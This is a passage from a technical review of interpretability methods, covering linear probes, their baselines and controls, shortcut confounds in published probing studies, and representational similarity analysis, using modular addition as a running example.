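| Dataset | Probe score | Floor | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human cells | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 / 0.37 = 57% |
| 20,000 cells from several donors | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.84 = 52% |

Most of the 0.81 score was available from sequencing depth. By this measure, scGPT had inferred about half of what it could have in both cases, despite the gap between 0.81 and 0.57.

Headroom can vanish in two ways. The floor rises to the ceiling if the variable stops depending on what the network has to infer. For example, if every cell were sequenced so poorly that technical noise swamped the real variation, depth alone would predict the precision almost perfectly. The ceiling can also fall to the floor, because the input no longer reveals the hidden quantity and even a perfect network could not infer it.

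In Garg's second experiment, small transformers received the results of several scientific studies, each with its margin of error, and had to estimate the underlying effect. To weight the studies correctly, they had to infer how much the true effects differed from study to study. When Garg moved the largest transformer to noisier studies unlike those in training, the probe's score for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The score fell because the noisier studies contained less information, not because the network's internal computation had broken down. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82% of the range between them, up from 78%.

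The result depends on the floor, which changes with what the researcher counts as a simple input. The ceiling is hard to estimate outside simulations, and underestimating it makes the network look better than it is. Garg also computed floors for published probes of places, truth, Othello boards and users' personal traits, and some of those claims held up better than others.

### Null results and perfect scores

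A low score is ambiguous too, because the variable may be absent or the probe may have had little chance of finding it. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied this in probes for social bias in six language models. They measured the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random text from one group higher than a random text from the other, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was about 1.0 on sentences that all mention gender explicitly, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic mixtures, where most sentences mention no group.

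Hai and Li derive the smallest fraction α* of relevant texts at which a probe can reliably beat chance on n texts:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here, s is the distance between the two groups' activations, in units of the spread within each group, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the rates of false alarms and misses the researcher accepts. With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) is about 5.1. If the groups are one unit apart, a test on 100 texts will usually miss the difference unless at least half of the texts are relevant. With 10,000 texts, only 5% need to be relevant. If the share of relevant texts is below that threshold and the test finds no difference, the study was too small to show that the model is unbiased.

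The same caution applies to a structural variable that matters on only a few inputs. A null result is informative if there was enough data and enough headroom, but even then it shows only that this kind of probe can't decode the variable from this layer, and another kind might.

A different problem with perfect scores is that they can't show further improvement. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code, through two trillion tokens of training. For each of 164 elements of the Python language, a linear probe had to tell real uses from lookalikes, such as "for" in a loop from "for" in a comment. The median accuracy was 65.3% before training, 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint after about four billion tokens, and 99.9% at the end, so by this measure the model learned almost nothing after the first checkpoint.

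Wilam identified the neurons that responded most strongly to each element and switched them off. Where Python's grammar dictates the next token, this raised the model's loss more than switching off the same number of random neurons did. The median difference was 0.06 at the first checkpoint, 0.25 after 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. The network came to rely more on these neurons during training, while the probe's accuracy barely changed. Amnesic probing also intervenes on the network, but it removes the decoded property itself from the activations.

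### The controls applied to modulo 5

Suppose a researcher probes a middle layer of a network that adds modulo 5. The layer might hold the plain sum as a single number. It might hold the plain sum as nine numbers, one for each sum from 0 to 8, with only the matching one switched on. Or it might hold the remainder in the same way, as five numbers, one for each remainder from 0 to 4. The network that never wraps could hold the sum in either of the first two ways, but it could not hold the remainder.

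| What the layer holds | Linear probe for the remainder | Large MLP probe | Linear probe on pairs that sum to 6, after training without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, one number | 76% at best | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Plain sum, nine numbers | 100% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Remainder, five numbers | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |

The 76% is the best score a linear probe can get when the activation is a single number. The probe can give each remainder only one unbroken stretch of the number line, so it does best by getting the sums from 2 to 6 right, which cover 19 of the 25 pairs.

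That 76% is also a sensible floor, because it is the score a linear probe gets from the plain sum alone. It leaves 24 points of headroom on the full set of pairs. If only 5% of the test pairs wrap, the floor is at least 95%, which leaves at most 5 points. An unrestricted probe would score 100% from the plain sum, leaving no headroom.

If the researcher gives each of the 25 pairs a random label in the control task, no probe can predict the labels of held-out pairs, so control accuracy is about 20% whatever the layer holds. A linear probe then has a selectivity of 80 points on both the nine-number layer and the five-number layer, so the control doesn't distinguish them. The researcher should instead give each plain sum a random label, because the probe can memorise labels by sum. The probe then scores 100% on the control task with the nine-number layer, for a selectivity of zero. The five-number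 layer represents sums of 0 and 5 identically, as it does 1 and 6, 2 and 7, and 3 and 8, so the probe averages about 81% at best, for a selectivity of about 19 points.

Leaving a whole sum out of the probe's training data, as in the last column, distinguishes the layers more directly. If the layer holds the remainder, pairs that sum to 6 produce the same activation as pairs that sum to 1, so the probe gets them right without having seen them. If the layer holds plain sums, training on pairs that sum to 1 doesn't teach the probe how to label pairs that sum to 6.

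The dataset has only 25 pairs, so the probe's scores need to be compared with scores from untrained networks. In a layer with 25 or more units, the activations for these pairs will usually be linearly independent, which lets a linear probe fit any labels. A perfect score on the pairs used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything. The researcher should hold out some pairs for testing and repeat the whole procedure on at least 20 networks with random parameters.

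Code length gives similar results to the control with random sums. Sending 25 remainders with no model takes 25 × log₂ 5, or about 58 bits. With the five-number layer, an ideal probe needs one example of each remainder, which takes about 12 bits to send, and the remaining examples take almost none. With the nine-number layer, it needs one example of each sum, which takes about 21 bits.

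## Cases where probes found a shortcut instead of the concept

A probe can itself take a shortcut, predicting the right labels from something that merely correlates with the concept, regardless of how the network uses its inputs. In each case below, a probe's high score seemed to support a claim, but a later control offered a simpler explanation for at least part of the score. Some of the claims still held in a weaker form.

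### Reasoning mode in Qwen3-14B

A probe may be able to tell from a language model's activations whether a question calls for deduction (applying a rule), induction (generalising from examples) or abduction (choosing the best explanation). *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this shows that the model has a separate internal mode for each kind of reasoning. The test used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers.

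The experiment used 750 questions, 250 from each of three public datasets. LogiQA 2.0 supplied the deductive questions, ARC-Challenge the inductive ones and αNLI the abductive ones. A linear probe was fitted at every layer to the activations at the last token of each question. Its accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and 100% at layer 32.

A probe on the model's activations told deductive, inductive and abductive questions apart with 100% accuracy. But every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so a probe that recognised the dataset would also score 100%. The datasets differ in vocabulary and subject, and αNLI questions have two answer options where the others have four. A control experiment used regression to predict each activation from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's answer, then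 subtracted the prediction and probed what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

This looks decisive, but the probe would have failed whatever the activations contained. Because the regression knows the dataset, it subtracts roughly the average activation of that dataset from each question:

r_i ≈ h_i − (average of h over all questions from the same dataset)

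After the subtraction, all three groups have almost the same average activation. At zero weights, the slope of a linear probe's loss depends only on how far each group's average lies from the overall average. If the groups have equal sizes and averages, the slope is zero, so the best probe has all its weights at zero and gives each group a probability of one third. The same procedure would lead to the wrong conclusion that a layer with one number for each remainder modulo 5 doesn't hold the remainder, because subtracting the average activation for each remainder leaves nothing.

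Dataset and reasoning mode coincided perfectly, so regressing out the dataset also removed the mode. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed real signal, and they leave a version without the dataset label to future work. The study shows that the claim about reasoning modes is unsupported, but it does not show that the claim is false.

The paper offers two further results as evidence that the model reasons in the same way on all three kinds of question. One comes from comparing the model's written answers with short descriptions of each mode. The closest description matched the intended mode 42.5% of the time, which the paper calls only marginally above chance. But on 750 answers, this is about five standard errors above the chance rate of 33.3%, and the paper had said beforehand that a significant excess would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. The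 excess could also come from the subject matter of the answers.

The other result comes from steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes. On questions the model had got wrong, the researchers pushed its activations from the average for one mode towards the average for another. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 31.7% for random vectors of the same size. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the targeted one, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With at most 15 questions, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

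A fair test would put all three kinds of reasoning into one format, or compare different kinds of question within a single dataset. So far, the results show only that layer 32 holds enough information to identify the dataset.

The same confound affects probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text in training. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses one such probe, built by another team, that reached an AUC of 0.698 on Wikipedia passages. The passages from the training data were all older than the others, and a classifier with no access to the model can separate such sets by topic and style. When both sets came from the same dataset, the AUC was 0.540 for texts the model had seen once and 0.519 for texts it had seen twice. Those texts may have left only a faint trace in the model, so the low scores don't prove that the first result was due entirely to topic and style.

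Braun tried to correct for surface differences by estimating their effect and subtracting it. One audit then gave p = 0.0075, which appeared to indicate memorised text. But the estimate varied across random splits of the data, and when Braun accounted for that variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

### Places, truth and users

When a cue in the text reveals the label, a researcher can measure how much the cue explains without examining the network. Garg did this for several well-known claims about Llama-2, a family of models from 2023. These models are long out of date, so the re-analysis is a check on the published evidence and is of little use for understanding current models. For each claim, Garg trained a simple classifier on fragments of the input text, using the same training examples as the original probe, and took its score as the floor. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because nobody can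 compute the true value for these tasks. This makes the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that a probe recovers look too low. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the share, so the shares below are approximate.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places, and the dates of people and events, from the activations for their names. Garg's baseline used only the groups of two to four letters in each name.

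| What the probe predicts | Floor from spelling (R²) | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Coordinates of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
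| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

The spelling of place names explains a surprising amount about their locations, presumably because a name often reveals its language, and some US names in the data include the state. The world and US claims still hold, because the probes recover most of what spelling leaves unexplained. But the probes could be recovering remembered facts about each place, and their scores don't show that the model uses those facts as a map.

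The New York scores don't support the original study's suggestion that larger models may form a model of the city. The study based this on the 70B model scoring higher than the 7B one, but the 70B model's score of 0.36 is within the margin of error of the floor (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B model's score is below it. Names that contain a borough or a street number already indicate roughly where a place is. The original study also found that probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of their training.

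The claim about truth was that a single direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others. Predicting truth from wording alone was close to chance on most of the datasets, but it reached 99% accuracy on statements that one number is larger than another and 97% on the "smaller than" version. For example, a sentence that begins with "ninety" and says this number is larger than another two-digit number is probably true. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on either dataset is therefore almost no evidence that the probe found truth rather than this shortcut.

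Testing the probe on a different dataset is more informative, because cues in the wording rarely carry over.

| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy from wording | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and their countries, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
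| Cities and their countries, plain only | The same, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows support the claim, since the wording of number comparisons gives a classifier no clue about which translations are right. The last row shows a probe taking a shortcut. A "larger than" statement is true exactly when the first number is bigger. A probe that learned to detect "the first number is bigger" would be wrong on every "smaller than" statement, and the 13B model's probe was wrong on 93% of them. Training on both kinds of statement removes the shortcut, because the first number is then bigger in some true statements and some false ones. These results are evidence for a general truth signal, but a probe finds it reliably only if its training data include statements in which the obvious cues don't match the truth. The signal might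 still be something that accompanies truth in all these datasets, such as how familiar a statement looks.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user. They trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes. Garg's text classifier scored 92% to 98% on the same conversations, and all the probe scores fell within the classifier's margin of error. The classifier did about as well on the user's messages alone, because the role-played users had written the attribute into them. When Garg trained it on conversations by one language model and tested it on those by another, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had relied partly on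 the writing style of the model that played the user. The chatbot may still model its users, but the probes' accuracy can't show that it does. Testing this would require conversations in which the user doesn't reveal the attribute.

### Concepts in photographs

In image recognition, researchers often treat the weights of a linear probe as a "concept vector", a direction in the activations that represents a concept such as horse or car, and take the probe's high accuracy as a sign that the vector is right. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to train such probes for 148 concepts on ResNet50, a photograph classifier, without showing the probes the concepts themselves.

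Researchers trained an ordinary probe for horses on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 photographs that contained no horse but that the probe labelled as horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from ordinary photographs without horses. They tested both probes on real photographs of horses. Across all 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and the probes trained only on photographs without the concept averaged 74%, where chance is 50%. The two probes' vectors for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for sink and toilet. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

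Some of that similarity follows from the design. The second probe was trained on photographs chosen by the first, so it would partly resemble the first even if the first had mostly learned to detect horses. A photograph chosen by mistake might show a cow, which shares real features with a horse.

A separate test avoided this problem by replacing the background of each test photograph with a random one that did not contain the concept. The ordinary probes' scores fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. The most resistant probes, which were trained on outlines of the object and gave a feature the same weight wherever it appeared in the picture, fell from 73% to 61%. The probes may not account for the whole drop, because random backgrounds make strange pictures that could also disrupt the network itself. Still, maps of the evidence behind each decision showed that probes for cars often responded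 to the road, and probes for buildings to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

The vectors did capture some information about their concepts. A small push along the dog vector raised the scores of ResNet50's more than one hundred dog-breed categories in about 70% of cases, compared with close to 50% for most other categories. Several late layers showed no such effect, although accuracy tends to be highest in late layers.

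### Equally accurate probes

Accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing between probes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a small example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. Two probes are meant to measure T, but one outputs T and the other outputs T + 0.8N. The second gives at least 1 to every review that praises the service and at most 0.8 to every other review, so both probes classify perfectly. But removing only the praise for the food from a review lowers the second probe's "service" score by 0.8.

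Klein looked for such blends in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein trained the probes on data in which the target and an irrelevant attribute agreed 90% of the time, then tested them on texts edited to change only the irrelevant attribute. Klein divided the average change in a probe's score by the gap in score between the two target classes. A result of 0 means that the edits did not change the score on average, and 1 means that they moved it as far as a change of class would. The table gives the range for the Qwen probes that were statistically tied with the most accurate one.

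| The probe should measure | The edit changed only | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a restaurant's service | Praise for the food | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Whether a biography is of a surgeon or a nurse | The person's gender | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Whether a product review is negative | Use of the first person | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Whether a product review is negative | Use of negation | 0.03 to 0.12 |

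The cause was mostly the probes' training data. In natural reviews, people use the first person about equally often whether they like the product or not. When Klein's sampling made first-person use correlate with sentiment, probes picked it up at least as readily as negation, which is actually more common in bad reviews. When the target and the irrelevant attribute were independent in the training data, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero for biographies and product reviews. For restaurants it fell less, to between 0.02 and 0.28 in Qwen, partly because the directions for good food and good service are close together in the activations.

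The probes still measured their targets. Every restaurant probe that performed close to the best shifted by roughly a full class gap or more (0.84 to 1.19) when an edit changed the service. Klein also found an easy way to choose better probes: pick the one that does best on examples where the target and the irrelevant attribute disagree. For Qwen, this lowered the food shift from 0.69 to 0.54, and to 0.34 when the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the irrelevant direction. This method reduced accuracy only slightly. The restaurant result is based on few texts, because only 86 of 210 edits passed checks by two language models. Klein tested one or two irrelevant attributes per task, so a probe that passes may still be sensitive to another.

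### Probes without labels

An earlier line of work tried to do without labels altogether, because nobody has reliable labels for what a model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to find truth by its logic: a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. Their method takes a yes-or-no question, adds "yes" to make one text and "no" to make another, and trains a probe p on the two activations. In its original form, it minimises

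[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

Any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be, for example, having an even number of letters. Set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term is then h − h = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. The probe has a perfect loss even if h is unrelated to truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the researchers ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla,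 a 70-billion-parameter model that is now outdated.

Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised methods for finding probes that predict whether a film review is positive. The methods worked well on the original texts. When the researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the other half, the probes predicted sentiment no better than chance, and many of them perfectly separated the "Banana" texts from the "Shed" texts. In another experiment, each text mentioned what a reviewer named Alice thought, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. This may not mean that the model represents Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe could simply detect whether two words in the text match.

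Probes trained with labels on the same activations worked well in all the experiments, so the sentiment was still decodable. The method had wrongly assumed that logical consistency would single it out. The researchers suspected that more sophisticated consistency conditions would fail too, because a model that can simulate other people's opinions would also represent those opinions consistently.

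### Confounded labels, cues in the input, blended directions

Probes find a shortcut instead of the concept for three main reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Addition modulo 5 illustrates all three. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents wrapping, meaning whether a + b is at least 5.

If the ten wrapping questions come from a file that writes "4+3" and the fifteen others from one that writes "1 + 2", the labels are confounded with format. Reasoning modes and the older and newer Wikipedia passages had the same problem. No calculation on the activations can fix it, because every wrapping question is in one format and every other question is in the other. The researcher has to write every question in both formats.

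Even with uniform formatting, the input contains cues that help predict wrapping. Wrapping is more common when a is large, so the rule "it wraps if a is 3 or 4" is right on 19 of the 25 pairs, or 76%. A probe that scores 76% may have learned only this rule. The researcher can measure this baseline before training any probe, as Garg did for place names and number comparisons.

A probe can also score 100% while mixing wrapping with the size of *a*, as Klein's restaurant probes mixed service with food. Comparing 1 + 4 with 4 + 1 would reveal this. Both sums wrap, so a probe that measures only wrapping would give them the same score, while a mixed probe would score 4 + 1 higher. In exact tasks, researchers can make such comparisons perfectly, without needing language models to check the edits.

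One could also measure the blend directly, as the angle between the probe directions for the concept and the cue. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, measured this angle in networks that had themselves learned a shortcut. Singh fine-tuned two small models to judge sentiment on data where 99% of the examples carried a cue, such as capital letters in negative reviews. In Llama 3.2 1B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.28, and accuracy on reviews without the cue was 49%, compared with 93% for a model trained without the cue. When the cue was a speaker label in front of each review, a probe could still decode it easily, but the cosine was below 0.01 in both models. Gemma 3 1B kept 84% accuracy on reviews without the label.

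Llama's results don't fit well with Singh's conclusion that a decodable cue does little harm if its direction is separate from the concept's. When the cue was the speaker label, Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower on reviews without the cue than on reviews with it, even though the cosine between the two directions was near zero. When the cue was word overlap between two sentences, the cosine was higher but the gap was only 15 points. So a network may still use a cue whose direction is at right angles to the concept's.

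## Representational similarity analysis and the geometry of numbers

A researcher has to fit a probe to data, and the probe can pick up cues during fitting. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not require fitting because it uses only the distances between activations. A researcher can check whether those distances match the task's rules better than they match a suspected shortcut.

### From activations to a score

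RSA comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare brain recordings with computational models, but nobody knows which neuron corresponds to which unit of a model. Distances avoid the problem. However many numbers each system uses, it gives one distance for every pair of inputs, so a brain and a network produce tables of the same size. The procedure is short:

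1. Choose n inputs and record a layer's activation for each.
2. Compute the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. The table of these distances is the dissimilarity matrix. It is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so it holds n(n−1)/2 separate values.
3. For each hypothesis, write down the distances it predicts for the same pairs.
4. Correlate the measured distances with each set of predicted ones.
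5. Shuffle the labels of the inputs many times and repeat step 4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match the hypothesis at least as well as the true labels do.

The usual distances between two activations are the straight-line (Euclidean) distance and 1 minus their correlation. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations for comparing the measured distances with a hypothesis's predictions, because a hypothesis usually predicts which pairs are farther apart but not by how much.

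### Five remainders, on a line or on a circle

If a layer represents only the magnitude of the five remainders modulo 5, it places them on a line, with 0 and 4 at opposite ends. If it represents the structure of modular addition, it may place them on a circle, where 4 is next to 0. Small networks trained on this task often arrange numbers in circles.

| Pairs of remainders | Distance on the line | Steps around the circle |
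|---|---|---|
| 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–2, 1–3, 2–4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0–3, 1–4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0–4 | 4 | 1 |

Over the ten pairs, the line distances have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the circle distances have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average product of the two is 3.2, so the covariance is 3.2 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.2, and the correlation is

r = 0.2 / (1 × 0.5) = 0.40

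A layer that encodes only magnitude therefore scores 0.40 against the circle. A researcher who tested only the circle might take that as modest evidence of modular structure.

A partial correlation solves this by measuring how well the layer matches the circle once the line has explained what it can:

r(layer, circle | line) = (r_LC − r_LN · r_CN) / √((1 − r_LN²)(1 − r_CN²))

Here r_LC is the layer's correlation with the circle, r_LN is its correlation with the number line, and r_CN = 0.40. The table applies the formula to three made-up layers. The compressed line places each remainder n at log(1 + n), so larger remainders are closer together. The spiral is a circle of radius 1 that also rises by 0.3 with each remainder.

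| What the layer holds | Match with circle | Match with line | Circle, controlling for line | Line, controlling for circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Compressed line | 0.31 | 0.88 | −0.09 | 0.87 |
| Spiral | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The compressed line's apparent match with the circle disappears, while the spiral keeps both matches because it contains both arrangements. The partial correlation for the line is undefined in the first row because the circle explains every distance in that layer.

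Researchers can control for several rival explanations at once. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared language models with brain scans in a regression that also included the distances in an untrained model and differences in stimulus length, so similarity that came only from the architecture or from text length did not count as learned.

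Five inputs are too few for the shuffling test. There are 120 ways to order five labels, and ten of them (five rotations, in either direction) leave the circle's distances unchanged, so even a perfect circle gets p = 10/120 = 0.083. Using all 25 questions as inputs solves this, because each remainder then appears five times. Shuffling still tests the match only on the chosen inputs. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* offers methods that treat the inputs as a random sample, so the conclusions extend to new inputs of the same kind.

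Ties also need care, since the circle predicts only two different distances. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation, for such hypotheses because other coefficients tend to favour simplified hypotheses with many ties over the true one. τ_A takes every pair of distances, counts the pairs that both lists order the same way, subtracts those they order in opposite ways, and divides by the total number of pairs, which is 45 here. The magnitude-only layer scores 0.33 against the circle, and a perfect circle scores only 0.56 because 20 of the 45 pairs are ties.

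RSA also can't score some layers on these five inputs. Suppose a layer holds the remainder as five numbers, with only the matching one switched on, which is ideal for a linear probe. Every pair of remainders is then the same distance apart, so the distances don't vary and can't be correlated with anything. With all 25 questions, a researcher can instead test whether questions with the same remainder are close together and all others are equally far apart, and this layer matches that pattern exactly.

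Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a close relative of RSA that machine-learning researchers often use to compare networks. It starts from similarities instead of distances. After subtracting the average activation, one takes the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j in one network (K_ij) and in the other (L_ij), and computes

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

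where each sum runs over all i and j. For the five remainders, CKA between the circle and the line is 0.51. It also gives the layer with one number per remainder a score, 0.71 against the circle, although that layer has no circular order. High CKA values can therefore arise without the arrangement a researcher has in mind.

### What the distances show about number

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues made an early use of RSA on number in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019). They trained networks on unlabelled pictures of dots. In such pictures, the number of dots, which is the structural variable, usually rises with their total outline length and area, so a network could use either as a cue to number. The researchers built their pictures so that number, dot size and spacing varied independently. They then compared the distances inside their best network with the distances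 that each feature predicts, and scored each match with τ_A.

| Feature | After one pass through the pictures | After 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull (the smallest outline around all the dots) | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Total perimeter of the dots | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Number of dots | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The match with the number of dots fell during training, even as the networks got better at telling which of two pictures had more dots. Testolin and colleagues suggest that the networks had separated the features more cleanly, which would lower their match with any single one. The table can't settle this, because number and perimeter are tied at the end. The networks' choices were more informative. Measured as an angle, where 0° from number means choosing by number alone, the trained networks were 4.5° from number and 16.0° from perimeter. After a single training pass, they had been closer to perimeter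 (11.7°) than to number (15.6°). These are small networks from 2019, so they illustrate the method but are no guide to current models.

Language models also arrange numbers consistently across tasks. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and other number properties. Their models ranged from BERT to Qwen2.5-Math, which has extra training on mathematical text. They mainly used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit another and measures the remaining error. The error between tasks averaged about 0.010, and it rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when they shuffled the number labels.

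The numbers mostly lay in order of size, but different tasks used different directions in the activations. For most pairs of tasks, the main directions for one accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the other. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction separating odd from even numbers was almost at right angles to the direction for size (88.8°). The direction for prime numbers was closer to the size direction (68.8°), which makes sense because primes become rarer as numbers grow. BERT, a 2018 model that calculates poorly, also has an orderly number line, so this geometry doesn't require good arithmetic.

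*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied how Google's Gemma 4 12B represents the result of a sum or subtraction given as text or as an image. In a late layer, the study isolated 13 directions that carry the number but have no direct effect on the digit the model is about to write. Distances between numbers along these directions had an average correlation of 0.765 across the four kinds of question, compared with 0.545 for 13 random directions that also had no direct effect on the digit. If 1 is the ceiling, the chosen directions close a little under half of the gap that the random ones leave.

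They then compared arithmetic with a task that needs none, such as repeating the number 43. To make the comparison fair, they drew one correctly answered arithmetic question for each number from 10 to 89 and repeated the draw 200 times. They compared the arrangements using RSA and a fitted alignment, which learns a rotation and rescaling on some numbers and tests them on others.

| Comparison | Fitted alignment (cosine) | Correct number retrieved | RSA |
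|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with other arithmetic | 0.655 | 57.9% | 0.633 |
| Repetition with arithmetic | 0.690 | 65.1% | 0.518 |

Repeating a number is slightly closer to arithmetic than one kind of arithmetic is to another when measured by the fitted alignment, but clearly farther away when measured by RSA. This disagreement held in all 200 draws. A perfect alignment would imply a perfect RSA score, because rotating and rescaling a set of points does not change which distances are larger. Here neither is close to perfect, and the two measures weigh the errors differently. The fitted alignment depends on the direction of the change from one number to another, whereas RSA depends on the order of all the distances.

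Juan and colleagues cautiously conclude that the 13 directions hold a general state for the number the model will produce, whether it computed that number or copied it. The orderly arrangement therefore shows that the model has an answer, but not how it got there.

The same study points out that RSA and CKA give identical scores whether two conditions use the same directions or rotated versions of them. This helps when comparing two networks, whose axes are arbitrary, but it is a drawback inside a single network, where a later layer that reads a number from one direction will miss the same number stored in another. In Gemma, text and images use different directions for the same numbers.

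### Similar distances from different mechanisms

Two networks can also have similar distances between their internal representations because of the inputs a researcher picked. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. To build an extreme case, they trained one network normally to sort photographs into ten categories. For a second network, they added a single coloured pixel to every photograph, and the pixel's position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between the ten categories inside the first network.

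The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified photographs perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, while the normal network did not use the pixel. On photographs that contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was nearly as high as between two normally trained networks. Networks whose pixel positions did not mirror the normal network's distances scored much lower, even though they relied on the pixel just as heavily. In a similar experiment, networks that relied on a small patch matched recordings from a monkey's visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

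Dujmović and colleagues had to engineer these coincidences, but they argue that similar ones can happen in practice because natural categories are nested. Cats resemble dogs and differ from ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses shape and one that uses colour may arrive at similar distances. The experiments also suggest comparing networks on images that lack the shortcut. On photographs without the pixel, all the shortcut networks had low RSA scores with the normal one.

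Removing the coincidence matters just as much in modular addition. The network that never wraps places each of the 25 questions on a line at its plain sum, from 0 to 8. On the 15 questions that don't wrap, its distances correlate at 0.77 with distances on a circle of remainders, because the sum and remainder are the same number and questions with the same answer are at distance zero under both hypotheses. On all 25 questions, the correlation drops to 0.14, because questions such as 4 + 1 and 0 + 0 are far apart on the line but in the same place on the circle. The drop comes entirely from the choice of questions, since the network's activations haven't changed. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the test inputs a modulation effect.

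### Different distances from the same computation

The opposite error is to take a low score as a sign that two networks compute different things. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to report two features: an easy one, the value of a single input, and a hard one, the parity (sum modulo 2) of four other inputs. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the activations of the layer before the output. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any trace of the parity.

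Training first on the parity, the hard feature, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap vanished when the researchers also counted every pattern of the parity's inputs as part of its representation. So part of the missing variation was in the intermediate steps, which a network can organise in several ways. The easy feature also had an advantage before training, since a linear probe could decode it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

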